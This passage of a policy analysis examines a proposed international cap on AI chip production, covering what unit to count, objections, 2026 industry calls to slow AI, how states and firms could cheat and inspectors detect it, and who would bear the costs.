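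The companies are investing heavily. In January 2026, TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. But this investment takes a long time to produce chips, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the waits for new fabs and data centres are growing. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt expect a shortage of skilled workers to limit growth over the next decade, though they think a significant expansion is plausible.

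Fab capacity currently limits the supply of AI chips. A legal cap at today's level of output would therefore change little at first, but would start to restrict production as the new fabs opened. A cap meant to stop the total stock of chips from growing would restrict production immediately.

### What should a cap count?

The effect of a cap on AI chips depends heavily on the unit it counts, as three generations of Nvidia chips show. According to Nvidia's specifications, the A100 of 2020 performs about 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, the H100 of 2022 about 989 trillion and the B200 of 2024 about 2,250 trillion. The A100 and H100 each have one large logic die and up to 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, while the B200 has two such dies and up to 192 gigabytes.

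Suppose all AI chips were A100s in 2020, governments froze output that year, and makers had switched entirely to B200s by 2024. The last column of the table shows how much annual output of computing power would have grown despite the freeze.

| Unit | AI chips it could miss | Effect on other chips | When supply would fall | Growth under the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | Few | Large, since phone and PC processors use the same fabs | After several months | 3.6 times |
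| Finished AI chips | Those just outside the definition | Small | Almost at once | 7.2 times |
| Total computing power | Those just outside the definition | Small | Almost at once | None |
| HBM | Those that use other memory | Could free capacity for ordinary memory | Within months | 3.0 times |
| EUV machines | Those printed on older machines | Large, for phones, PCs and memory | After years | Not fixed |

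Capping the number of finished chips is simple but does little to limit growth, because a maker can put more silicon into each chip. Limiting wafer starts works better, but a cap on all leading-edge wafers would also restrict the supply of phone chips. Officials could count only the wafers that carry AI chips, but they would have to check what each wafer was for.

HBM makers could respond to a cap on HBM by selling more ordinary memory, which is currently scarce, so the cap would benefit some buyers outside AI. But companies such as Cerebras and Groq have built AI chips without HBM, and a cap would encourage others to do the same.

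EUV machines are the easiest to count, since ASML sells only about 50 a year. However, a limit on new machines would not reduce output from those already in use. It also would not cover chips made without EUV, which include SMIC's output and the A100 chips that TSMC made.

Total computing power is the best measure for a cap. Scher and colleagues already measure clusters this way, in "H100-equivalents". They argue that officials can easily tell current AI chips from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Measuring speed also looks feasible. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, US rules from January 2026 require an outside laboratory to confirm that chips are no faster than their makers report.

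The rules would have to specify the precision at which a chip's speed is measured, because an H100 does about twice as many operations a second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. They would also have to cover chips sold with some of their speed locked, since makers might unlock it later. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that Intel already sells processors with features that it can switch on after the sale.

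Limits on equipment could reinforce a cap on computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, finds that controls on fabs weaken as the amount of computing power that matters shrinks, because a secret fab could then be small and simple. It suggests tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. A treaty might therefore set the annual cap in computing power and also count EUV machines to stop anyone from preparing to exceed it.

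### Objections to a cap

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. Auditors in the factories would check that new chips went to monitored sites. Many critics called these rules Orwellian, but the blog replies that the United States has long regulated addictive medicines in much the same way. It guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, and points out that Xanax, a controlled sedative, costs only $14 a month.

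That answer works well for tracking chips but poorly for capping their output. Xanax has no production quota, because US quotas cover only more tightly controlled drugs. Adderall has one, and patients have faced shortages. A cap that kept chips scarce would raise their price by much more than the cost of paperwork.

A cap on output would also restrict chips whether they were meant for a dangerous training run or a hospital's diagnostic tool, while limits on use could, at least in principle, treat the two differently. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for the computing power used in high-stakes training runs, with a fixed total and easier terms for developers with better safeguards. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses rules on how companies divide their computing power. Kokotajlo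 gives the example of requiring them to use 80% of it to serve customers.

Limits on how chips are used do less harm to society than a shortage of chips would. But inspectors have to keep checking what goes on inside every large data centre, and a company or state that threw them out would still have all its chips. *Plan A* relies mainly on limits on use, so Kokotajlo needs a way to destroy data centres if the deal fails.

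Better algorithms weaken any hardware limit because they let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that a fixed threshold would soon be out of date and want experts to revise it regularly. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on AI algorithms, a far more intrusive measure than a chip cap. Without some such measure, the delay a cap provides would shrink each year.

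Scarcity would also push AI developers towards ordinary chips, though this is not a serious problem yet. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and says the largest successful run on scattered machines reached about 0.1% of that scale. But *Plan A* allows for tradable quotas on consumer chips if their output heads towards twice today's level, and a tight cap on AI chips could make that happen sooner. Scher and colleagues expect little effect on other chips, yet their draft would stop members from selling even non-AI advanced chips to non-members without permission.

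Finally, a cap makes hidden chips more valuable. A secret stock of 100,000 chips matters less when everyone else has tens of millions than when nobody can legally get more. Advocates of a cap have to show that it would slow the open projects without letting a secret one overtake them.

Some of these objections are about timing as much as principle. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI if they later judged it too dangerous. It considers a regime, based on Scher and colleagues' draft, that would send new chips only to monitored data centres. A government could start tracking chips this way now and decide about a cap later.

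### The 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. These companies are among the biggest users of AI chips, so it matters whether they were asking for fewer chips.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes three steps, none of which, as he describes them, is a cap on chips. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. A limit on the rate of progress could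 in theory include a limit on computing power.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in late November, proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing. In it, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". As Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help build the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It could use the same chips to serve customers in the meantime, so neither delay would necessarily reduce its chip orders.

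Amodei does want to restrict who gets the chips. In the November essay, he calls for "holding the line on export controls". In an essay published in June, he sought tighter controls and a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and keep adversaries out, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. While chips are scarce, an export ban mostly changes who buys them. TSMC can sell the chips barred from China to other customers, so world output stays the same.

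Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. In the past, struggling producers usually asked governments to organise cuts in output. This request comes from the chip industry's customers at the height of a boom, and it would not limit their supply of chips.

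Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, note that some people think the president could use competition law to stop the companies from coordinating. In a similar case, the Irish beef processors' agreement violated European law. Leicht says the industry would first have to decide what to pace, and suggests models' capabilities or the way companies allocate computing power. In mid-September he reported that President Trump was not interested and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei says it has also backed steps similar to embedded evaluators.

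China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's first call as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this partly reflects a fear that the United States wants to contain China's economy, and thinks Beijing could change its position if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. A production cap would be harder for Beijing to accept than slower research. Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power keeps Chinese labs from catching up, and quotas based on past output would make that shortage permanent.

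## How a chip cap could be cheated on and what would detect it

A government that disliked its chip quota could refuse to sign the treaty, or sign and then let its chipmakers exceed the limit. Producers and governments found many ways around earlier caps. Some of these broke the rules, but several of the largest shortfalls came from legal ones.

| Method | Earlier example | Scale | Equivalent for chips |
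|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated baseline | Kuwait's reported oil reserves, 1980s | Up about 40% | Expanding, or overstating past output, before quotas are set |
| Closing idle plant | China's steel cuts, 2016 | About 30 million of more than 80 million tonnes closed | Giving up lines that make other chips |
| Unreported output | CFC-11 in China, after 2012 | 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year | Undeclared dies, machines or fabs |
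| Open overproduction | OPEC, 2010–19 | 16% over quota | A state that ignores its quota |
| Relabelled product | New CFC-12 sold as recycled gas, 1990s | Unknown | AI chips sold as something else |
| Official protection | Unapproved aid to European steelmakers | Proceedings against six countries in 1983 | Governments that shield their own chipmakers |
| Legal slippage | US cotton, 1933 | Harvested area down 18%, crop unchanged | More computing power from each wafer |

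### Which methods would work in a fab

If governments announced a cap before they chose the base year, chipmakers could easily inflate their baselines by expanding faster, and so claim larger quotas. The Montreal Protocol prevented this in developed countries by using a year that was already over, but AI chip output grows too fast for that to work well. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. If annual output has grown at the same rate, a base year two years in the past would set the cap at about 19% of today's output. Governments that wanted a gentler cut would need more recent figures, which firms would have had more chance to influence.

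Officials would also have to find out how much each firm had produced. Epoch AI explains in its *Methodology* how it estimates wafer numbers from TSMC's published revenue. Its quarterly figures for one of TSMC's most advanced processes in 2025 are 4% to 13% higher than another group of analysts' figures. A firm that overstated its past output by a tenth might therefore escape notice unless inspectors could see its production records.

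Leading-edge fabs have little idle capacity to close, but they make many chips that aren't for AI. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity, and Apple alone probably used more wafers from the newest process than all four combined. If a treaty required TSMC to cut its advanced wafer output by a tenth, the company could in principle take the whole cut from phone and PC chips and make as many AI chips as before. Phone makers would object, but AI companies might well outbid them for the remaining wafers.

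Unreported output could come from a fab's declared machines, from extra machines hidden inside it, or from a secret fab. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers how inspectors might detect each. A secret fab is the least likely for now, because a leading-edge fab is enormous and needs equipment from a handful of suppliers, whereas China's illegal steel furnaces were small and cheap. Koopmanschap and Barten, in *How to Catch a GPU*, think nobody could currently build a secret fab that makes leading AI chips.

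A declared fab could more easily understate how many of its dies work. Suppose it starts 10,000 wafers with room for 60 dies each, and reports that 60% of the dies work when 75% do. It would declare 360,000 working dies and hide another 90,000. Typical figures for advanced chips range from 50% to 85%, according to Epoch AI, so neither number would look strange. However, the hidden dies would still need memory and packaging.

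Chips would be harder to relabel than gas cylinders. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that contract manufacturers such as TSMC can see much of what they make. Designers also depend on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and laboratories can take finished chips apart to work out their performance. The paper proposes these checks for an agreement that restricts research on better AI chips, but they would also help inspectors spot an AI processor sold as an ordinary graphics card. The checks would not stop a company from designing a chip that fell just below the legal definition.

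### How much a wafer cap would leak

If a cap held wafer starts constant while the computing power on each wafer rose by 30% a year, annual output of computing power would reach about 2.2 times its original level after three years (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3), even if every chipmaker complied with the cap.

The 30% is only an assumption. Published figures give higher rates, although none of them measures computing power per wafer directly:

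| Measure | Growth a year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate | 30% | 2.2 times |
| Per logic die, Nvidia A100 (2020) to B200 (2024) | 38% | 2.6 times |
| Per dollar spent on AI chips, since 2023 | 49% | 3.3 times |
| Per Nvidia data-centre GPU | 62% | 4.3 times |

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rate, with performance at 16-bit precision doubling every 1.43 years. Part of this gain comes from the second large die in the newest GPUs. Epoch AI's rate per dollar also reflects changes in price.

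The 38% annual rate, compounded over four years, gives the 3.6-fold growth in the earlier example of a wafer freeze. It is the closest of these rates to a rate per wafer, provided that dies stayed about the same size and the same share of them worked. But progress was very uneven. Performance per die more than tripled from the A100 to the H100, then rose only 14% from the H100 to the B200.

A wafer cap would still slow growth a great deal. Computing power that grows 2.3-fold a year increases twelvefold in three years, but under the cap it would increase only 2.6-fold over the same period. To stop the growth, governments would have to cut wafer starts for AI chips by about 27% every year. After three years, fabs would be starting only 38% as many of these wafers as before, leaving them a lot of spare capacity they could use to cheat.

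A cap would also give chip designers a new reason to save wafers. In Nvidia's Rubin generation, the circuits that communicate with other chips move to separate small dies. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that this frees perhaps 20 to 30% of the main die for more calculating circuits. If a cap counted only the wafers used for main dies, this redesign would increase the computing power from each counted wafer. Nvidia made the change for commercial reasons, when no cap was in place.

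A cap on high-bandwidth memory would become less effective at a similar rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory on Nvidia's GPUs doubles about every 3.3 years. Computing power has grown faster than that, so computing power per gigabyte has risen by about 32% a year.

### What inspectors could check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests inspecting fabs to find out how many and what kind of chips they make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates such inspections, using cameras, stock audits and employee interviews, as highly feasible within a year.

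*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) is more cautious. It rates the readiness of fab inspections, including checks on a maximum number of chips, as medium, meaning they would take significant effort to put into practice. It rates the readiness of verified fab shutdowns as high, because satellite images and electricity use would reveal whether a fab was running. A complete ban on new AI chips would therefore be easier to verify than a cap, since inspectors would not need to work out how much an operating fab was producing.

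Inspectors could start by checking electricity use, as European steel inspectors did. They could judge whether a fab's declared wafer starts were plausible from its power use and its purchases of blank wafers and chemicals, but they could not tell which chips were on the wafers. If AI chips take up 10% of a company's advanced wafers, a 20% overrun in AI chips adds only 2% to its advanced wafer total, or nothing if the company makes fewer phone chips to compensate. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

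ASML knows where it has delivered each EUV machine, and its service records would give a rough idea of how heavily customers use them. Inspectors could compare these records with the machines they found in each fab, and check the building plans for hidden rooms. But these checks would not distinguish AI chips from phone chips, and they would miss SMIC's output.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also suggests putting instruments on the machines and checking everything that leaves the site. Both would reveal more than electricity bills do, but chipmakers would have to let foreign inspectors close to some of their most valuable secrets.

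Inspectors could learn more about AI chip output from memory deliveries, because AI chips used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so making a million of them takes about 297 million gigabytes if 3% fail during packaging. If SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had delivered 330 million gigabytes, inspectors could ask what had happened to the other 33 million, which would be enough for about 110,000 more chips. If Nvidia said it was holding the memory in stock, inspectors would have to go and count it. This check would miss AI chips that use other kinds of memory.

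Packaging is probably the best stage at which to count chips. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 87% of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging process behind almost all high-end AI chips. Epoch AI has also published an estimate of over 90%. In the mature version of the process, 95 to 99% of packages work, so if 100,000 packages enter the plant, inspectors can expect 95,000 to 99,000 working chips to come out. If they know only that a fab has made 100,000 dies, the number that work could be from 50,000 to 85,000.

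The main gap in this check would be an undeclared second packaging plant. Inspectors would therefore have to follow the dies from the fab to the packaging plant and make sure the manufacturer destroyed those it called faulty.

They would also need to allow for delays. Logic wafers are finished about ten weeks before the completed chips ship, according to Epoch AI, so comparing wafers and chips from the same month would raise false alarms whenever output was growing. Sales figures can be even more misleading. A cap that counted sales would have missed the roughly 700,000 unsold H200 chips that Nvidia reportedly had at the end of 2025.

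Serial numbers would let inspectors track chips after they leave the plant. An inspector could pick numbers at random and ask a data centre to show those chips. Ordinary serial numbers are easy to copy, so Scher and Thiergart suggest giving each chip a secret cryptographic key or a physical feature that is hard to forge, which they think would take one to three years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that such protections need only reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, not make it impossible. But a chip that the manufacturer never declared would not be on any list of serial numbers.

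Each check has a gap, but together the checks cover different companies in several countries. To hide 100,000 chips made by TSMC, someone would have to falsify the die, memory and packaging records so that they all matched. Auditors missed China's undeclared CFC plants, but an undeclared packaging plant would have to get its memory from one of the three memory makers.

### Chips that already exist

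A production cap would not affect the chips that companies and governments already own. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that new production is much easier to watch than hidden chips, because so few companies make the essential parts. They use figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million went to China without a named owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

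Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of these chips too, which would leave roughly a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary buyers who have no reason to publish what they own. A million is therefore a rough upper limit on the number of chips a cheat could already have hidden, and it would be enough to fill a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

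Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it limited its search to large sites. A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s is usually visible in satellite images, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four sites below that level.

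The 10,000 figure is based mainly on that one program. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out.

If governments tracked all new chips, this hidden stock could not grow, and its chips would age. But treaty negotiations could take years, and a government that planned to cheat would use that time to buy and hide chips. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to begin soon because it gets harder the longer governments wait.

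### When a government is the violator

All these checks work best when the host government wants to know whether anyone is cheating. European governments did not always want to know this about steel aid, and OPEC governments themselves decide to exceed their quotas. A government that considered AI essential to its security would have a stronger reason to cheat, and it could forge records, warn a fab before inspections and threaten employees who talked. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

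The history of nuclear inspections gives some reason for confidence about declared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no case in which a state tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a plant under the standard inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries, and its routine inspections were not the main source of information in any of them, though almost none of these countries had accepted its stricter inspection rules. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the 1991 Gulf War. But intelligence can be slow. The United States took about five years to accuse Russia of developing a missile banned by a 1987 treaty, about as long as scientists needed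 to find the new CFC-11.

China would be the hardest country to check. Records for a chip made by TSMC come from companies in several countries, but China is building its own supply chain, and one government would have power over every company in it. Inspectors there would have to rely more on their own instruments, on foreign intelligence and on suppliers outside China.

The main answer to this objection is that a government that expelled the inspectors would still need foreign machines, parts, memory or design software, and the few countries that supply them could cut it off together. Its fabs would probably keep running for a while on spare parts, but they would struggle to expand or move to a new generation of chips.

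The threat to withhold chipmaking equipment would be strong against Taiwan or South Korea but much weaker against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. American companies make much of the world's chipmaking equipment and design software, and the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are unlikely to cut off the United States because they depend on it for their security. China already cannot buy EUV machines, so suppliers have used their most powerful sanction, though they could still withhold older machines and servicing. A treaty could offer China better access in return for compliance. Other countries could later withdraw that access, but in the meantime it would help China build the capacity they fear.

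### Penalties for companies and states

To deter cheating, fines on companies would have to be much larger than the steel fines. Epoch AI estimates that the parts and manufacturing for an H200 cost about $3,480. The similar H100 sold for about $31,000 in 2025. Research and other costs hardly rise when a company makes one more chip, so nearly all of the difference would be profit. A fine would therefore need to be about $28,000 per excess chip, or $56,000 if inspectors caught only half of them. If the cap raised chip prices, the fine would have to rise too.

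Governments would need to fine both the manufacturer and the chip's designer. TSMC earns about $18,500 for a wafer of this kind, or roughly $440 per good die if 42 dies work. A fine of a few thousand dollars per chip would remove TSMC's gain, but the designer could reimburse TSMC and still make a large profit.

Withdrawing a licence would be a much heavier penalty, but a government could hardly use it against TSMC, because phone and PC makers depend on the company too. A more realistic penalty would be to subtract the excess, or perhaps twice the excess, from the company's next quota. OPEC+ has a similar rule, but its members have kept postponing the compensating cuts. A chipmaker would find it harder to postpone its cuts if inspectors at the packaging plant could stop shipments above the reduced quota.

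Other governments could use trade sanctions against a state that cheated, as well as the supplier cut-off. Barnett and colleagues also describe a plan in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Such threats might deter a government that did not fear trade sanctions, but they could also start a war over ambiguous evidence, such as a discrepancy in memory deliveries.

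The supplier threat lasts only as long as chipmaking stays concentrated among a few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten think the industry is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, but Ansari warns that the opportunity is narrowing. He cites estimates that controls built into the chips themselves would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. He thinks the industry may not stay concentrated for much longer than those five and a half to eight years.

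## Who would pay for a chip cap and who would gain

A chipmaker under a cap would lose very profitable sales, so compensating it looks far more expensive than closing an idle shipyard or a loss-making steel mill. But the cap would also raise the price of every chip it still sold, so chipmakers as a group might need no compensation, depending on how buyers respond.

### A cap a quarter below demand

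The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity buyers want falls when the price rises by 1%. Suppose that without a cap, buyers would purchase 10 million AI chips a year at $30,000 each, spending $300 billion, and that governments then limit output to 7.5 million. The price would rise until buyers wanted only that many. If the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, the new price is $30,000 × (1/0.75)^(1/e).

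| Elasticity | New price | Change in price | Change in revenue | Change in gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $53,300 | +78% | +33% | +53% |
| 1.0 | $40,000 | +33% | 0 | +8% |
| 1.5 | $36,300 | +21% | −9% | −4% |

The last column assumes that each chip costs $7,500 to supply, which gives a gross margin of 75%. Nvidia earned about the same margin, 74.8%, in the quarter to October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Producers save the cost of the chips they no longer make, so their gross profit rises at any elasticity below about 1.3.

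### How strongly do buyers respond to price?

Most published estimates of how demand responds to price cover AI services, not chips. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put the short-run price elasticity for language models just above one. Part of that response comes from users switching to a cheaper seller, so total use should respond less to price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many companies' models, finds that demand is inelastic overall, but that some models became so cheap that people used them for far more tasks.

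Other papers assume an elasticity. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses 0.2 to 0.7, partly because computing is a small share of what AI services are worth. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) expects an elasticity above one, because lower prices make new applications worthwhile.

Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of AI output plunged in 2026, usage surged and growth in spending slowed sharply. A price elasticity of demand near one would produce that pattern, but so would a lower one if demand was also growing for other reasons, which it surely was, so the pattern doesn't settle how elastic demand is.

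Demand for chips should be less elastic than demand for the services that run on them. If chips make up half the cost of a service, a 10% rise in chip prices raises that cost by 5%. If the service's elasticity is 1.1, its use falls by 5.5%, so the elasticity for chips is 0.55. Memory prices also suggest that buyers respond weakly at first. The price of some types of DRAM rose by more than 600% in 2025, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), even though supply had not collapsed.

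Buyers find ways to economise over time. Meta has said it will keep some older data centres running longer because it cannot get enough new servers. SK Hynix says some customers are stacking fewer layers of memory on each chip to stretch a limited supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Better algorithms have a similar effect. An elasticity of about 0.5 therefore looks more realistic than 1.5 for the first year or two of a cap, but it could be quite wrong after that.

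All of this assumes that buyers want more chips than the cap allows. In late November 2026, some sellers had unsold servers and rental rates were slipping, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. If uncapped demand fell by a quarter, the cap in the example would no longer restrict output, and a quota would be worth nothing.

### Who would collect the rent

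The current shortage gives some idea of how the industry would divide a scarcity rent. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix kept 80% of its revenue as operating profit (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026), Nvidia kept 67% (based on figures in AiSeek, *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue*, 2026), and TSMC kept 58.7% (张, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*). The SK Hynix and TSMC figures include non-AI chips.

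According to Epoch AI's figures for 2025, the designer of an AI chip kept nearly all the profit on it. Memory makers have since gained bargaining power. 潘's *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏* cites a seller of Nvidia servers who said Nvidia could ask almost any price, but that memory makers were now putting the same kind of pressure on Nvidia. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That would fit with suppliers taking a larger share of the profit.

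Who gained from a cap would depend largely on who held the quotas. If TSMC held them, it could raise wafer prices and take profit from Nvidia. It might not take all of that profit, since CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple even when others would pay more. If Nvidia and the other designers held the quotas, TSMC would have idle lines and little power to raise its prices. A cap on high-bandwidth memory would favour SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

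Long contracts would delay these changes. SK Hynix has signed supply agreements with 14 customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Most run for five years within an agreed price range. Those customers would keep part of the rent until the contracts ended. But a cap could also prevent chipmakers from delivering what they have promised. SK Hynix says its DRAM and high-bandwidth memory are effectively sold out until 2029, counting orders still under negotiation. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers recently rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. Legislators who imposed a cap would have to decide who bears the loss on contracts that it made impossible to fulfil.

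Anyone who already owned AI chips would also gain. The cost of renting an H100 rose by 40% in the shortage, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. A cloud company that rents out 100,000 H100s all year at $2 an hour each would bring in an extra $700 million from a 40% rise, with no new investment. Big cloud companies would gain on the chips they had but lose on those they wanted to buy, so they would do worse the faster they had planned to grow.

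### Who would lose

In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, buyers pay $100 billion more a year and get 2.5 million fewer chips. They also lose whatever they would have earned with the missing chips. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argues that cloud companies have already lost revenue this way, without a deliberate cap, because TSMC's investment cuts in 2023 and 2024 later slowed the growth of AI.

The largest buyers could afford higher prices. Five American companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI. University researchers could not afford them, and the US programme that gives them computing time has $30 million for the year. Small developers who rent computing power by the hour are also exposed to price increases. Nebius, a cloud company, raised on-demand prices by about 30% in June, and Amazon raised some rental prices by about 20% in July. AI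 companies could eventually pass much of the cost on to users, because their competitors would face the same increase, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been in a price war.

Phone and PC makers might gain from a cap that applied only to AI chips, because it would free some factory capacity for other products. Analysts expected the memory shortage to shrink the smartphone market by 13% and the PC market by 11% in 2026.

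Equipment makers would sell fewer machines and collect none of the rent, which would go to the owners of existing plants or quotas. TSMC is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once, up from its usual four or five, and planned to spend up to $64 billion in 2026. A cap below planned output would leave some of those fabs unneeded. Construction workers would lose jobs, and places such as Arizona, where TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion, would lose expected tax revenue.

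Past compensation schemes would have done little for people who miss out on jobs because a cap stops a fab from opening. China could count the steelworkers whose mills closed and paid to resettle them, but nobody can prove that they would have worked in a fab that never opened.

### Free quotas, auctions, taxes and buyouts

Governments could decide who keeps the rent by choosing how to impose the cap. The table continues the example, with figures in billions of dollars a year. Buyers pay the same price in every row with a cap. Without a cap, producers would earn a gross profit of $225 billion a year.

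| Scheme | Producers, e = 0.5 | Government, e = 0.5 | Producers, e = 1.5 | Government, e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free quotas | 344 | 0 | 216 | 0 |
| Auction or tax | 169 | +175 | 169 | +48 |
| Buyout with public money | 400 | −56 | 273 | −56 |
| Buyout paid for by a levy | 344 | 0 | 216 | 0 |

Free quotas let producers keep the whole price increase. OPEC members, European steelmakers and Japanese chipmakers all had some version of this arrangement, which helps explain why many of them accepted it. Producers might lobby to keep a cap after it is no longer needed.

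The tax row assumes that chipmakers still receive $30,000 a chip and the government takes the rest. Chipmakers lose the profit on the quarter of their sales that the cap eliminates. Auctioning permits would raise the same amount as the tax if firms bid what the cap adds to the price. They could bid more, because a permit is worth their entire profit on a chip, or much less, because a handful of bidders could easily coordinate to keep their bids low. The US government has already tried taking a share of chip sales. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the government received 25% of the proceeds.

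A tax can also miss its target when nobody knows the elasticity of demand. Officials who thought it was 0.5 would set a tax of about $23,300 a chip to cut sales by a quarter, but if it was really 1.5, sales would fall by 58%. If they thought it was 1.5 and it was really 0.5, they would set a tax of about $6,300 and sales would fall by only 9%. Growing demand would also weaken the effect of a fixed tax. An auctioned quota fixes the number of chips and lets the price adjust, so it suits a government whose main concern is quantity.

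A publicly funded buyout is the worst option for taxpayers. The government would pay owners $56 billion a year to replace the profit on the lost quarter of output. Higher prices would bring the same industry another $175 billion at an elasticity of 0.5, or $48 billion at 1.5. A levy on the remaining producers, as in the British and Japanese shipbuilding schemes, would spare taxpayers this cost. At an elasticity of 0.5, the producers could pay the levy and still be much better off than without a cap.

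### Past payments on a common scale

Earlier schemes paid different people for different things, so any comparison is rough. The share-of-sales figure for steel is based on an assumed price of 300 ECU a tonne.

| Case | Who paid | Amount | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| British shipyards, 1930s | Builders | Levy on new ships | 1% of sales a year |
| Japanese shipyards, from 1978 | Builders | Levy on new ships | 1.3% of sales a year |
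| European steel, to 1983 | Governments | 33.1 billion ECU | About one year's sales; 218,000 ECU per job lost |
| US–Japan chip agreement | Chip buyers | $1.2 billion | Over $500,000 per American chip job added |
| Chinese steel and coal, 2016–17 | Central government | 52 billion yuan | About 47,000 yuan ($7,000) per worker |
| Chip buyout in the example | Government | $56 billion a year | 19% of uncapped sales every year |

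The steel figure counts loans at face value, and most of the money went to keeping mills open rather than closing them. The Chinese figure leaves out what owners and banks lost. Even so, paying chipmakers for lost profit would clearly cost far more than the schemes that bought plants. The annual payment in the example is nearly as large as TSMC's record investment budget for 2026. China's entire fund for displaced steel and coal workers, about $15 billion, would cover roughly three months of that payment.

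Looking after workers would be the cheap part. Even at $100,000 each, compensating 50,000 construction and factory workers would cost $5 billion once.

### Governments that own or subsidise chipmakers

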